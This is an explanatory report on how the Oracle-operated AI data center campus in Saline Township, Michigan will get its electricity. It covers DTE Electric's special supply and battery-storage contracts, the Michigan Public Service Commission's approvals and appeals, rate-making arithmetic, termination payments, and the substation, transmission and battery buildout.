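# Electricity supply for the Oracle data center in Saline Township, Michigan

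## The Saline Township campus and how Michigan regulates its power supply

The developer Related Digital is building a data center campus for artificial intelligence on farmland in Saline Township, south of Ann Arbor, Michigan. Oracle will rent and run the campus, and OpenAI will use it. The campus will get its electricity from the ordinary grid as a retail customer of DTE Electric, the regulated utility that serves southeast Michigan, and will pay Rate D11, the utility's standard rate for large customers. An Oracle subsidiary will also pay for batteries that DTE Electric will own or hire elsewhere in the state, the first of them in Branch, Gratiot and Montcalm counties.

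At full load the campus will draw 1,383 megawatts (MW), more than a good-sized power plant can generate. In December 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission (the Commission), which regulates the rates and service terms of the state's investor-owned utilities, approved two special contracts for the supply. A special contract is an agreement between a utility and one customer on terms that differ from the published ones. The Commission attached conditions and decided without a full hearing. The state's attorney general and several environmental groups have appealed. They dispute the utility's assurance that its other customers will not pay any of the cost.

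### The companies and their roles

The three companies announced the campus on 30 October 2025 as part of Stargate, which Bridge Michigan described as their joint venture. A few hours earlier, DTE Energy, the parent of DTE Electric, had told investors about a deal to supply 1.4 gigawatts to a data center it did not name.

Related Digital, the developer and landlord, is building the campus with the investment firm Blackstone. The tenant is Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. DTE Electric (2025) wrote in its application to the Commission that Green Chile Ventures plans to lease and operate the data center, and named it as the customer under both contracts. OpenAI will use the computers but is not a party to either contract.

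Company statements often name Oracle instead of its subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures. In February 2026, for example, DTE Energy told investors that revenues "from Oracle" would cover the cost of powering the site. Green Chile Ventures owes that money. If it failed to pay, DTE would have to rely on Oracle's parent guaranty, a promise to pay the subsidiary's debts.

### Size, schedule and financing

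The campus has three buildings of 550,000 square feet each, on 250 acres of a 575-acre site. DTE Electric expects the load to begin in January 2027 and to reach its maximum by December 2027, though Green Chile Ventures may push that back by up to a year. Some power for construction could flow sooner.

*Saline River at center of permit request* (Braddock, 2026) described the campus as under construction at the end of July 2026, when a new permit request involving the river came up. Oracle, which now calls the campus the Barn, repeated in September that it would pay its own electricity costs and invest in battery storage, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

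The project's financing was in some doubt at first. According to Planet Detroit, the *Financial Times* reported on the eve of the Commission's December 2025 vote that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would not back the project after talks with Oracle stalled. In April 2026, Related Digital and Blackstone announced that they had secured the financing but did not give the amount.

Published estimates of the campus's cost vary widely. The first reports put it at about $7 billion, and township officials used an original figure of $4.8 billion when they considered a tax break. By July 2026 the estimate had passed $43 billion, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026). The figures may differ partly because they count different things, since computing equipment can cost far more than the buildings that house it. The contracted power was 1,383 MW in the Commission's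 orders of both December 2025 and March 2026.

### What "25% of DTE's load" means

News outlets put the campus at about a quarter of DTE's system, but they use different measures. Bridge Michigan wrote that it would raise the utility's "power demand" by roughly 25%, while Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* gave the load as about 25% of the utility's "current peak capacity". Peak demand is the most power that customers draw at any one moment, usually on a hot summer afternoon. Annual sales are the total energy they buy over a year. A customer that runs day and night makes up a much larger share of annual sales than of peak demand.

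The utility's own figures point to annual sales. In a report on its energy-saving programs, DTE Energy equated savings of 912 gigawatt-hours with 2% of planned retail sales, and its legal minimum of 665 gigawatt-hours corresponds to 1.5%. Either pair implies sales of about 44 to 46 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours). A load of 1,383 MW running without a break uses:

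1,383 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 12.1 terawatt-hours a year

That is about 27% of annual sales, or 25% if the campus runs at a little over nine-tenths of its maximum on average.

The 25% is best read as a share of the energy DTE Electric sells in a year, not of its peak demand. For 1,383 MW to be a quarter of the peak, the peak would have to be about 5.5 gigawatts. But annual sales of 44 to 46 terawatt-hours mean an average draw of more than 5 gigawatts, including nights and mild spring days. If DTE Electric's peak is around twice its average, which is common where people use a lot of air conditioning, the campus would equal about 13% of it.

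### Capacity and energy

Regulation of the supply also distinguishes between capacity and energy. Capacity is the ability to deliver power when it is most needed, measured in megawatts. Energy is the amount delivered over time, measured in megawatt-hours. A battery adds capacity because it can discharge on a hot evening when the grid is short of power, but it adds no net energy because it must first charge from the grid and loses a little energy in the process.

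The regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), sets the capacity each utility needs by adding a reserve margin to the utility's expected demand at the time of the regional peak. The margin is sized so that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. DTE Electric must also show the Commission each year that it can meet its obligations four years ahead. The requirement rises as the campus ramps up, and the utility projected that its existing resources would not be enough in every season, so the deal includes batteries to add capacity. The energy to run the computers will come separately from DTE Electric's power plants and its purchases on the wholesale market.

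### How a utility's spending becomes a customer's bill

DTE Electric cannot set its own prices. When it builds something, a substation for example, the cost goes into its rate base, the total of its investments that customers have not yet paid off. Each year the utility may collect a revenue requirement, which covers its expenses and a return on the rate base. In simplified form:

revenue requirement = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

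Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of equipment costs $100 million and lasts 15 years, and the allowed return is 7%. In the first year, customers owe $6.7 million in depreciation and $7 million in return, for a total of $13.7 million before operating costs and taxes. By the eleventh year, they have paid off two-thirds of the investment, so the return has fallen to $2.3 million and the total to $9 million. New equipment therefore adds the most to bills in its early years, whereas the campus's own payments will build up gradually.

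The utility then divides the total among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industry, in a cost-of-service study based on the costs each class causes. The formula depends on the type of cost. *Brief of Appellants* (2026), filed by the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club, which oppose the approval, describes two of these formulas. The Commission allocates transmission costs by each class's contribution to monthly peak demand, and fuel costs 90% by energy use and 10% by that contribution to the peak. A very large customer with a steady load changes everyone else's share under both formulas.

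The Commission sets a utility's rates in a formal proceeding called a rate case. A utility may file one every 12 months, and the Commission must decide it within ten months (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2025). In DTE Electric's most recent case, which ended in February 2026, the Commission allowed the utility to collect another $242.4 million a year, mainly for grid upgrades and tree trimming, with a 9.9% return on shareholders' equity. The increase added $4.93 a month to a typical household bill, according to T&D World's *Michigan PUC Approves Additional $242.4 Million for DTE Electric Investments* (2026).

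DTE Electric recovers fuel, purchased power, transmission and renewable energy costs through a separate charge per kilowatt-hour, the power supply surcharge. Everyone who buys power from DTE Electric pays it, and Green Chile Ventures will too. Retail open access customers, who buy their electricity from another supplier, pay DTE Electric only for delivery. This small group matters because a change that raises delivery charges and lowers the cost of power leaves them worse off.

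Contract approval comes before any of these steps. When the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) approved the first batteries for the campus, it said that it was not approving any method of allocating or recovering their cost, and that it would review the cost in a rate case once the batteries were running. Other customers will therefore not see the full effect of the campus on their rates until future rate cases.

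### What the Commission controls, and how it decides

Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who publicly supported the project, appointed all three members of the Commission. The Commission regulates the rates that a data center pays and the terms on which a regulated utility serves it. It can require terms that protect other customers if a very large customer leaves. It has no authority over where a data center goes or how the developer builds it, and it does not issue permits or rule on water use, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC to hold public hearing Dec. 3* (2025).

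Saline Township controls zoning, and its board voted against rezoning the site in September 2025. Related Digital sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, and the two sides settled the following month. The Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy handles permits for wetlands and streams. Many residents who objected to the project over zoning, wetlands, or streams went to the Commission, which had no power to act on those objections.

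The Commission can decide a utility's application in a contested case, where outside parties can obtain documents, present evidence and cross-examine the utility's witnesses. It can also grant ex parte approval based on the application alone. Michigan law generally requires a hearing when a change in rates would raise the cost of service, but allows ex parte approval of a change that "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to customers. DTE Electric argued that its contracts met that test, and the Commission agreed. Much of the appeal depends on whether the test covers only the immediate effect of an approval, or also increases that follow in a later rate case.

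Because of this choice, the Commission ruled about seven weeks after DTE Electric applied, whereas a rate case can take ten months. It held an online public hearing during those weeks, and people had submitted more than 5,500 written comments by the morning of the vote. Residents could speak at the hearing, but nobody could question a witness under oath or see the blacked-out parts of the contracts.

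### Timeline, October 2025 to December 2026

- 30 October 2025: Oracle, OpenAI and Related Digital announce the campus.
- 31 October 2025: DTE Electric applies for ex parte approval of the two contracts. It later has this filing removed and files again on 3 November.
- 6 November 2025: Attorney General Dana Nessel asks for a contested case.
- 3 December 2025: The Commission holds its online public hearing.
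- 18 December 2025: The Commission approves both contracts with conditions, which it summarizes in the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025).
- 8 January 2026: Nessel petitions for a rehearing, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Petitions MPSC for Rehearing on DTE Data Center Special Contracts* (2026).
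- 15 January 2026: DTE Electric files a letter accepting the conditions.
- 5 February 2026: Nessel announces a motion to reopen the case, arguing in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen ‘Conditional Approval’* (2026) that the utility has not fully agreed to the conditions.
- 27 March 2026: The Commission unanimously denies both requests, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026).
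- 27 March 2026: The Commission approves the first 332 MW of batteries for the campus. The Michigan Public Service Commission newsletter gives a total of 1,332 MW for that day, which includes 1,000 MW that DTE Electric had already planned for other needs.
- 17 April 2026: Nessel takes the case to the Michigan Court of Appeals, as she announces in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval* (2026).
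- April 2026: Related Digital and Blackstone announce that they have secured financing.
- 14 July 2026: The township board approves a tax abatement for Oracle but caps it at the original $4.8 billion project cost, as reported by Lee (2026), in *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*.
- 6 August 2026: The three environmental groups file their appeal brief, and so does Nessel, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026).
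- 1 October 2026: Allnutt (2026), in *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, reports that the Commission has approved DTE's contracts for a second large campus, Google's 1-gigawatt project in Van Buren Township.
- December 2026: DTE Electric's deadline for filing its next integrated resource plan, the long-term plan for power plants and storage that the Commission reviews.

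## What DTE Electric and Oracle's subsidiary agreed

The two special contracts between DTE Electric and Green Chile Ventures are dated 22 October 2025, eight days before the companies announced the campus. Under the primary supply agreement, DTE Electric will sell the campus its electricity. Under the energy storage agreement, Green Chile Ventures will pay for batteries that DTE Electric will build or rent. A third contract, between DTE Electric and the landlord, covers the local equipment that connects the site to the grid. DTE Electric did not include this contract in its request for approval.

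The public copy of the two special contracts omits much of their wording. The fullest account of the terms is the written testimony of Neal Foley, DTE Electric's director of electric marketing, who helped develop them. His testimony was part of DTE Electric's first filing, dated 31 October 2025, which the utility soon replaced. The Commission's later summaries match the October version on contract length, minimum billing demand and termination.

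Green Chile Ventures already qualified for Rate D11 and could have taken service without a special contract. Foley testified that the extra terms secure a long commitment from a very large customer and protect other customers from financial risk. The main differences are these:

| Term | Ordinary large customer on Rate D11 | Green Chile Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | 5 years | To 28 February 2045 |
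| Minimum for power supply demand charges | 65% | 80% |
| Minimum for distribution demand charge | 50% | 80% |
| Payment for leaving early | None stated | At least 24 months of minimum charges until early 2043 |

### How long the supply agreement lasts

The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) gives the supply agreement's length as 19 years. Foley reached about the same figure by counting from the Commission's approval. Under the contract, however, the term starts on the day the campus first receives service. If that happens in January 2027, the term will last a little over 18 years, about 17 of them at full load.

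Green Chile Ventures can extend the agreement twice, by ten years each time, if it gives notice at least 24 months before the current term ends. DTE Electric must then tell the company which rate schedule will apply and which contract terms would have to change, so an extension does not guarantee the existing rate or terms.

### The price, and the limits on changing it

Under the supply agreement, Green Chile Ventures will pay Rate D11 and all applicable surcharges rather than a separate price, and the rate will change whenever the Commission revises it. If a government introduces a charge on carbon emissions, DTE Electric must bill the campus for it on the same basis as other customers.

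Green Chile Ventures can switch to a different rate, but it must request the change 24 months ahead and cannot make the request until 24 months after the campus reaches full load. If the campus reaches full load in December 2027, the earliest possible switch is in December 2031. The Commission must have approved the new rate after the supply agreement took effect and determined that no other group of customers subsidizes it. Such a rate may well exist by then, because in December 2025 the Commission ordered DTE Electric to propose a separate tariff for very large customers.

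The contract also bars Green Chile Ventures from switching to another electricity supplier. The company may "under no circumstances" become a retail open access customer during the term.

In both contracts, DTE Electric warrants that the campus is not on "a rate that causes residential customers to subsidize" the cost of serving it. The warranty is meant to help Green Chile Ventures qualify for a Michigan sales tax exemption. Households could not sue to enforce the version in the supply agreement, because that agreement gives rights only to the two companies. DTE Electric would not owe Green Chile Ventures anything if Green Chile Ventures did not get the exemption.

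### The minimum bill

Rate D11 includes three demand charges, which are based on a customer's peak power draw in kilowatts rather than its energy use in kilowatt-hours. Two of them help pay for power supply, and the third pays for distribution, the local part of the grid.

Foley said the two power supply charges ordinarily have a 65% ratchet, which normally means the customer pays for at least 65% of its own earlier peak demand. For distribution, he said, the customer pays for its highest demand of the past 12 months or for 50% of its contracted capacity, whichever is greater. In its summary, the Commission puts the standard minimum at 50–60%, slightly lower than Foley's figures, and does not explain the difference.

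Under the supply agreement, DTE Electric will calculate all three charges on the campus's actual demand or on 80% of its contracted capacity, whichever is greater. The contracted capacity rises in steps as the campus fills up and then stays at 1,383 MW. At full load the minimum is:

80% × 1,383 MW = 1,106.4 MW, or 1,106,400 kilowatts

A sample table in the contract puts the minimum charge at $19,030,455 a month, which gives the price per kilowatt and the yearly total:

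$19,030,455 ÷ 1,106,400 kilowatts ≈ $17.20 per kilowatt-month

$19,030,455 × 12 ≈ $228.4 million a year

Foley rounded the yearly total to $230 million. (At exactly $17.20 per kilowatt there is $375 a month left over, probably a fixed service charge.)

If the campus drew its full 1,383 MW, the demand charges would come to about $285 million a year, of which about $57 million depends on how much it actually draws. Floors of 50% and 65% on the same capacity would guarantee between $143 million and $186 million a year, depending on how the $17.20 is divided between power supply and distribution. Even that range overstates what the standard rate would guarantee if the campus never opened, because minimum charges based on past demand would then bring in very little. The 80% floor applies even if the computers never arrive.

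The 80% minimum applies to demand, not energy, although the Commission's summary describes it as 80% of "contracted electricity use". If the campus used no electricity in a month, it would owe the minimum demand charges but no energy charges or power supply surcharge. Foley argued that this is reasonable for fuel and purchased power, since DTE Electric would not have to buy any for the campus. But the surcharge also recovers transmission and renewable energy costs, which would remain. He relied on the minimum demand charges to cover that shortfall.

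The dollar figures could change too. They use the D11 rates in force when DTE Electric filed, which the sample table holds constant until 2045. The minimum bill will go up if the Commission raises the demand charges, and down if it moves some of those costs into the charge per kilowatt-hour, because the 80% floor does not cover energy charges.

### Delay and underuse

Green Chile Ventures can apply its 12 months of permitted delay to the whole schedule or to single steps in it, so full load could come as late as December 2028. The 2045 end date does not change, so a year's delay in reaching full load means a year less at full load.

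Green Chile Ventures cannot reduce the maximum. If Oracle equipped only two of the three buildings, for example, the subsidiary would still owe the minimum on 1,383 MW. DTE Electric commits to keep that much power available to the campus for the life of the contract.

Under the contract, neither company can recover lost profits or revenue from the other. DTE Electric is not liable for delays caused by events outside its control, as long as it gives notice and makes reasonable efforts to limit the delays. If Green Chile Ventures causes a delay, DTE Electric gets more time and can recover its extra costs.

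### The cost of leaving the supply agreement early

The termination payment is a number of months of minimum charges:

termination payment = minimum monthly charge × months owed

Before the tenth anniversary of full load, Green Chile Ventures owes for the months left until that anniversary or for 24 months, whichever is greater. After the anniversary, Foley testified, it owes for 24 months. His testimony omits a rule in the contract's sample table: once fewer than 24 months of the contract remain, the company owes only for those months, so the payment falls to zero by February 2045.

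These are some of the amounts in DTE Electric's sample, which assumes that the campus reaches full load on 1 December 2027:

| Contract ends in | Months owed | Termination payment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2029 | 102 | $1.94 billion |
| December 2030 | 83 | $1.58 billion |
| December 2032 | 59 | $1.12 billion |
| November 2035 to February 2043 | 24 | $457 million |
| February 2044 | 12 | $228 million |
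| February 2045 | 0 | $0 |

A slide in the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Public Hearing Case No. U-21990* (2025) describes this term as "at least 10 years" of minimum charges, while the Commission's later summary describes it as a payment of "up to 10 years' worth". Both are right, because the slide's figure includes the bills Green Chile Ventures would have paid before leaving, and the summary's figure covers only the payment due on leaving. For instance, if the contract ended in December 2030, Green Chile Ventures would have paid 37 months of charges at full load and would owe another 83, for a total of 120 months, or 10 years.

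Ten years of minimum charges come to about $2.3 billion. Minimum charges from December 2027 to the end of the contract would total about $3.9 billion at the same rates. From late 2035 until early 2043, ending the contract early would cost two years of charges, regardless of how much of the term remained.

The payment is a multiple of the minimum bill and does not depend on what DTE Electric has spent on the campus, so it could be more or less than the cost of equipment that nobody else needs. The sample also includes no discount for early payment, which favors DTE Electric because a sum paid at once is worth more than the same sum spread over several years.

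### Default, transfer and changes in the law

Either company defaults on the supply agreement if it misses a payment and does not pay within 20 days of receiving notice. Any other serious breach is a default if the company at fault does not fix it within 30 days, or 60 days if it has tried and needs longer. Bankruptcy is also a default. The storage agreement has similar rules for Green Chile Ventures, except that a missed payment counts only if the amount is undisputed, so the company could withhold the disputed part of a battery bill without defaulting for that reason alone.

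In general, neither company can transfer the supply agreement without the other's consent, which cannot be unreasonably refused. Green Chile Ventures does not need consent to pledge the agreement to its lenders or to sell shares in itself to investors financing it, but it remains liable for the bills in either case.

Either company could also end the supply agreement by giving notice if a change in the law made it illegal to carry out the agreement or made a large part of it unenforceable. Either could then end the storage agreement too. The clause does not mention a termination payment.

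Both contracts require a guaranty from Green Chile Ventures' parent. The Michigan Public Service Commission's slides also list a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not. According to Foley's testimony, DTE Electric can ask for the letter only if the parent's credit rating makes it necessary, a condition the slides omit. If the rating is high enough, the guaranty may be the only security. How well these terms would protect other customers depends on the amounts, which neither Foley nor the Commission's summaries give.

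### How Green Chile Ventures pays for the batteries

The energy storage agreement lets DTE Electric develop batteries up to the campus's maximum load and bill Green Chile Ventures for them. DTE Electric can build a battery, buy one that another company has built, or contract to use one that someone else owns, which is called a tolling agreement. It must submit each project to the Commission for approval before construction.

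DTE Electric charges a published rate under the supply agreement but bases its charges under the storage agreement on actual costs. For a battery that DTE Electric owns, the yearly charge is the revenue requirement, which the utility calculates as it would in a rate case, with depreciation over 15 years. The charge also covers the cost of financing the project during construction. Federal investment tax credits, spread over time, reduce the charge.

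For a battery hired under a tolling agreement, the charge is the agreement's yearly cost plus any financial incentive that Michigan law allows DTE Electric to earn on it. DTE Electric also adds a fee for managing the batteries in the wholesale market.

When a battery owned by DTE Electric starts operating, the company sets the first charge based on actual construction costs and a forecast of operating costs. At the end of each year, it adjusts the next year's charges for any difference between what it charged and its actual costs. Green Chile Ventures therefore bears the risk that batteries cost more to build or run than expected.

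These payments could be as large as the minimum bill for electricity. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026) on the first 332 MW of batteries for the campus puts their average cost at $14.40 per kilowatt-month. At that rate, 1,383 MW of batteries would cost about $239 million a year before any market revenue, though the later batteries may cost more or less.

The charges for each battery last 15 years from the day it starts operating, and the agreement ends when the charges for the last battery end. Foley said the 15 years match both the depreciable life of DTE Electric's own batteries and the length of the tolling agreements the utility intends to sign. DTE Electric expects the first batteries to start by mid-2027, so Green Chile Ventures will finish paying for them by mid-2042, nearly three years before the supply agreement ends. If Green Chile Ventures renews the supply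 agreement, that gap could exceed 20 years.

The two companies can extend the storage agreement only if both agree. If they do not extend it, DTE Electric might have to keep old batteries running or find other capacity for the campus, and Foley does not explain in the testimony who would pay for that.

### Who gets the revenue from the batteries

DTE Electric will decide when the batteries charge and discharge, and will offer them into MISO's markets alongside its other power sources. Green Chile Ventures will receive the money they earn. That includes payments for capacity, for energy and for ancillary services, the short-notice adjustments that keep the grid stable. DTE Electric first subtracts market costs, including the cost of the electricity that charges the batteries. In simplified form:

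monthly battery bill = battery charges + management fee − net market revenue

This exposes Green Chile Ventures to changes in market prices. The credit could cover much of the charge in a year when capacity is scarce and expensive, but Green Chile Ventures will pay nearly the full charge when capacity is cheap.

Foley said that DTE Electric will reduce the credit if a battery lowers the capacity that MISO counts from an existing wind or solar farm. This could happen because DTE Electric may put some batteries beside these farms and have them share a grid connection, which can carry only so much power at once. DTE Electric will subtract the farm's lost capacity, so Green Chile Ventures is paid only for the net capacity that the battery adds.

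### Leaving the storage agreement

Foley testified that Green Chile Ventures cannot choose to leave the storage agreement, although the change-in-law clause described above is an exception. If Green Chile Ventures defaults and DTE Electric ends the agreement, Green Chile Ventures owes the rest of the 15-year revenue requirement for every battery. Foley described this as the amount DTE Electric would have collected had the agreement continued.

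If a battery cost $100 million and earned a 7% return, as in the earlier example, Green Chile Ventures would pay $156 million over 15 years, leaving aside operating costs and taxes. If it defaulted after five years, it would have paid $63.7 million and would owe $92.3 million. Of that, $66.7 million would repay the rest of the investment and $25.7 million would be the return DTE Electric had expected over the next ten years.

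On paper, this payment is stronger protection than the termination payment in the supply agreement because it varies with the cost of the batteries. DTE Electric would also keep the batteries it owns and could continue to earn money from them in the market. Foley did not say whether DTE Electric would subtract those earnings from the payment or discount it for being paid early.

### What happens if the storage agreement ends first

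Because DTE Electric needs the batteries' capacity to serve the campus, section 2.4 of the supply agreement covers what happens if the storage agreement ends, changes or fails to win approval. The possible causes include a default by either company. The supply agreement does not simply lapse. Instead:

1. The two companies meet within ten business days to negotiate. They can agree on a new schedule for the campus's load, or Green Chile Ventures can agree to reimburse DTE Electric for the extra cost of serving it without the storage agreement. DTE Electric can refuse any solution that it reasonably believes would put its system at risk.
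2. If they have not reached agreement 30 days after that meeting, or by a later date that both accept, DTE Electric issues a new schedule of how much power it can deliver. It decides the amounts "in its sole discretion".
3. Green Chile Ventures has up to 30 days to accept the new schedule or end the supply agreement. If it does nothing, the new schedule takes effect.

If Green Chile Ventures leaves, it owes any termination payment due under the supply agreement and any amount due under the storage agreement. DTE Electric calculates the termination payment from the date the storage agreement ended, so Green Chile Ventures cannot reduce it by prolonging the talks.

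This procedure helps protect the grid because DTE Electric never has to deliver power that it cannot safely supply. Its effect on the minimum bill is less clear. Foley testified that the campus's maximum load cannot be reduced during the term, but the new schedule under section 2.4 completely replaces the old one and could set a lower capacity. The minimum bill is 80% of the capacity in the schedule, so it would presumably fall too. Losing the storage agreement could then also reduce the revenue that the supply agreement guarantees.

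### What is missing from the public version

Of the 43 pages in the public file of the supply agreement, 16 have searchable contract text or figures, five have only a title, and 22 have only a page header. Of the storage agreement's 35 pages, seven have searchable text, four have only a title, and 24 have only a header. These counts overstate how much text is hidden if DTE Electric turned whole pages into images to black out a few lines, as companies often do.

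The gaps include some of the most important provisions. In the supply agreement, these parts have no searchable text:

- most of the rules on when service starts, how the load grows and how DTE Electric calculates the bill
- the section that sets the termination payment, although Foley's testimony gives the formula and most of the sample table is public
- the section on credit support and the schedule of letter-of-credit amounts
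- the schedule of committed capacity during the first year
- the form of the parent guaranty.

The text missing from the storage agreement includes the conditions for the contract to take effect, the termination clause and its sample calculation, the rules for a default by DTE Electric, the guaranty and the letter-of-credit amounts. Nearly everything the public can learn about how the agreement works comes from Foley's description.

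The supply agreement defines a "Shortfall Capacity Rate" as the price in MISO's capacity auction for the zone named in the contract. The rule on shortfalls is in section 5.4, which has no searchable text, so a reader can't find out what counts as a shortfall or who would have to pay for it.

Each contract makes its own terms confidential. Before DTE Electric files the storage agreement with a regulator, it must work with Green Chile Ventures on redactions that limit disclosure "to the greatest extent possible under the circumstances".

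The Michigan Attorney General has objected that the Commission refused to let her office review the redacted contracts and check the collateral and exit fees. Her objection is stronger for collateral, because Foley explained in testimony how both exit fees work but gave no amounts for the letters of credit or guaranties.

Another public version may fill some of the gaps. BamSEC's *DTE Electric Co*, an index of the utility's filings with securities regulators, lists what appear to be the same two contracts as exhibits to an annual report. The supply agreement is 38 pages long and the storage agreement is 26. Asterisks mark the omissions in the supply agreement, where DTE Electric notes that the omitted information is "not material" and is of a kind that the company keeps private.

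## The substation, transmission upgrades and batteries that will serve the campus

To deliver 1,383 MW to what was recently farmland, DTE Electric has to build a new substation, and the owner of the region's high-voltage lines has to upgrade them. DTE Electric also plans to add batteries to provide the extra capacity it needs. The batteries will connect to the grid elsewhere in Michigan, so the campus will draw its power through the new substation whether they are charging, discharging or idle.

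### From the power plants to the campus

Power from DTE Electric's plants mixes on the transmission network with power from other generators in MISO's market, so nobody can trace the campus's electricity to a particular plant. High-voltage lines will carry the electricity to the substation, where transformers will lower its voltage, and local lines will take it to the buildings.

DTE Electric does not own the high-voltage lines. The owner is probably ITC Transmission, a former DTE Energy subsidiary that owns most of the high-voltage grid in southeast Michigan, but Neal Foley's testimony for DTE Electric mentions only the utility's "transmission provider". Using the provider's initial estimates, Foley put the total cost of the upgrades to connect the campus and the batteries at about $200 million, without giving separate figures for each. The total could change because the Commission had not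 yet approved any battery sites for the campus.

DTE Electric will build and operate the substation, which Foley expected to cost about $300 million. The landlord will contribute $40 million, and DTE Electric will ask to recover the rest through its rates. Under the supply agreement, DTE Electric is not liable for damage that electricity causes beyond the point of delivery, and Green Chile Ventures is not liable for damage on the utility's side.

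Both cost estimates date from October 2025. The supply agreement includes a schedule for energizing the site, but the public copy shows only the schedule's title. The campus was under construction by July 2026. It is unclear how far work on the substation and transmission lines had progressed by late 2026, although DTE Electric expected the campus to start drawing power in January 2027.

### Backup power at the site

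The batteries in the energy storage agreement will be in other counties, and their power will have to reach the campus over the same lines and through the same substation as the rest of its electricity. They will not keep the computers running if that local connection fails.

Foley's testimony does not mention backup generators at the campus, but the site may still have them. Large data centers usually have diesel or gas generators for outages, and a utility has little reason to describe a customer's own equipment when it asks for approval of a power contract. Backup power would also matter in a regional emergency, when the Commission's conditions affect whose supply DTE Electric cuts first.

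### How the campus raises the reserve requirement

DTE Electric's capacity requirement depends on how much its customers draw at the hour of the regional peak, plus the reserve margin. A data center that runs day and night will be drawing close to its maximum at almost any hour, including that one. Suppose the campus is using its full 1,383 MW and the reserve margin is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. DTE Electric's requirement would then rise by:

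1,383 MW × 1.05 ≈ 1,452 MW

MISO sets a separate capacity requirement for each season. Foley testified that DTE Electric's existing resources would not meet the higher requirement "in all seasons", which implies that they might meet it in some. He did not name the seasons or give the size of the shortfall, so his testimony shows that DTE Electric needs more capacity, but not that it needs a full 1,383 MW. The energy storage agreement allows batteries up to the campus's maximum load, regardless of the shortfall.

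### Why DTE Electric chose batteries

Under a method called direct loss of load, MISO credits a power source with the output it estimates that type of source would deliver when the grid is most likely to run short, rather than its full rated output. For example, a solar farm that produces a lot at noon gets little credit if those hours come after sunset.

Foley cited MISO's projections for summer 2030, which it published in November 2024. The last column shows how much of each resource DTE Electric would need for a credit equal to the campus's maximum load:

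| Resource | Share of rated power that counts | Amount needed for 1,383 MW of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Battery storage | 96.12% | 1,439 MW |
| Wind | 10.52% | about 13,100 MW |
| Solar | 4.80% | about 28,800 MW |

By this measure, wind and solar are poor sources of quick summer capacity. Batteries score well because DTE Electric can hold them in reserve and discharge them when supplies are tight. The percentages are forecasts for each type of resource, so the credit for a particular battery could differ. Foley gave only the summer figures. Batteries could be less useful in winter because a cold spell can keep demand high for longer than they can discharge.

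Even at 96.12%, the full set of batteries would not quite match the campus's load:

1,383 MW × 96.12% ≈ 1,329 MW

That is 54 MW less than the campus's maximum, and 123 MW less than its requirement with the illustrative 5% margin. DTE Electric would have to cover the difference with its other resources or buy capacity elsewhere. The gap is small relative to the campus's demand, but the claim that "Oracle pays for all the new capacity" is slightly too strong unless DTE Electric has that much to spare.

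Foley's comparison leaves out gas plants, which also run on demand and, unlike batteries, generate electricity. His case for batteries over gas depends more on his other two reasons, cost and speed. He said storage was "cost-competitive" but gave no prices for the alternatives. His argument about speed is easier to check. The Commission approved DTE Electric's last big gas plant, the 1,150 MW Blue Water Energy Center, in 2018, and it opened in 2022. The first batteries for the campus are due about 15 months after their approval. A gas plant approved in early 2026 would almost certainly have missed the campus's first years.

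### Where the energy will come from

Batteries can help meet demand for a few hours on the worst days, but power plants would still have to generate the 12.1 terawatt-hours the campus would use in a year at full load.

DTE Electric's recent battery purchases store about four hours of output. If all the campus's batteries are similar, they will hold:

1,383 MW × 4 hours ≈ 5,500 megawatt-hours

At full load, the campus will use about 33,200 megawatt-hours a day, six times what the batteries hold when fully charged. Other sources have to generate the energy that charges the batteries, including whatever is lost in storage. If the batteries lose 15% of the energy that goes in, a reasonable guess for this kind of equipment, a full cycle every day would lose about 0.36 terawatt-hours a year and add 3% to the energy DTE Electric has to supply for the campus.

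The campus's batteries would have more capacity than Blue Water, as the Michigan Public Service Commission noted when it announced the first approvals in *MPSC goes big on batteries, approving six energy storage contracts* (2026). Unlike Blue Water, which could generate up to 10 terawatt-hours a year, the batteries will not generate electricity, so the campus's energy will have to come from DTE Electric's existing plants, wholesale market purchases and any plants DTE adds. The new plants may include the 2.1 gigawatts of gas capacity described in *DTE will seek approval for 2 natural gas plants* (Allnutt, 2026).

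### The first three batteries

DTE Electric applied for approval of the first three batteries on 16 January 2026, the day after it accepted the Commission's conditions on the contracts. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) approved them ex parte on 27 March and denied the attorney general's request for a contested case. They are:

- Cold Creek Energy Center, 100 MW, in Branch County
- Fish Creek Energy Center, 132 MW, in Montcalm County
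- Pine River Energy Center, 100 MW, in Gratiot County.

Branch County is on the Indiana border, and the other two are in the middle of the Lower Peninsula. Their distance from Saline Township matters little for the capacity requirement, because MISO treats most of the Lower Peninsula as one zone.

DTE Electric will own all three. LG Energy Solution Vertech, the American storage division of the South Korean battery maker, will supply the battery modules. DTE Electric has hired Roncelli, J. Ranck Electric and Burns & McDonnell Michigan for engineering, procurement and construction.

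The batteries are due to start operating no later than the second quarter of 2027. The campus is due to start drawing power in January 2027, so its computers could run for up to six months before any of the new batteries are operating. That may not cause a shortage, because the load will start small and MISO's planning year begins on 1 June. DTE Electric will need much more capacity by the following winter, when the campus is supposed to be at or near full load.

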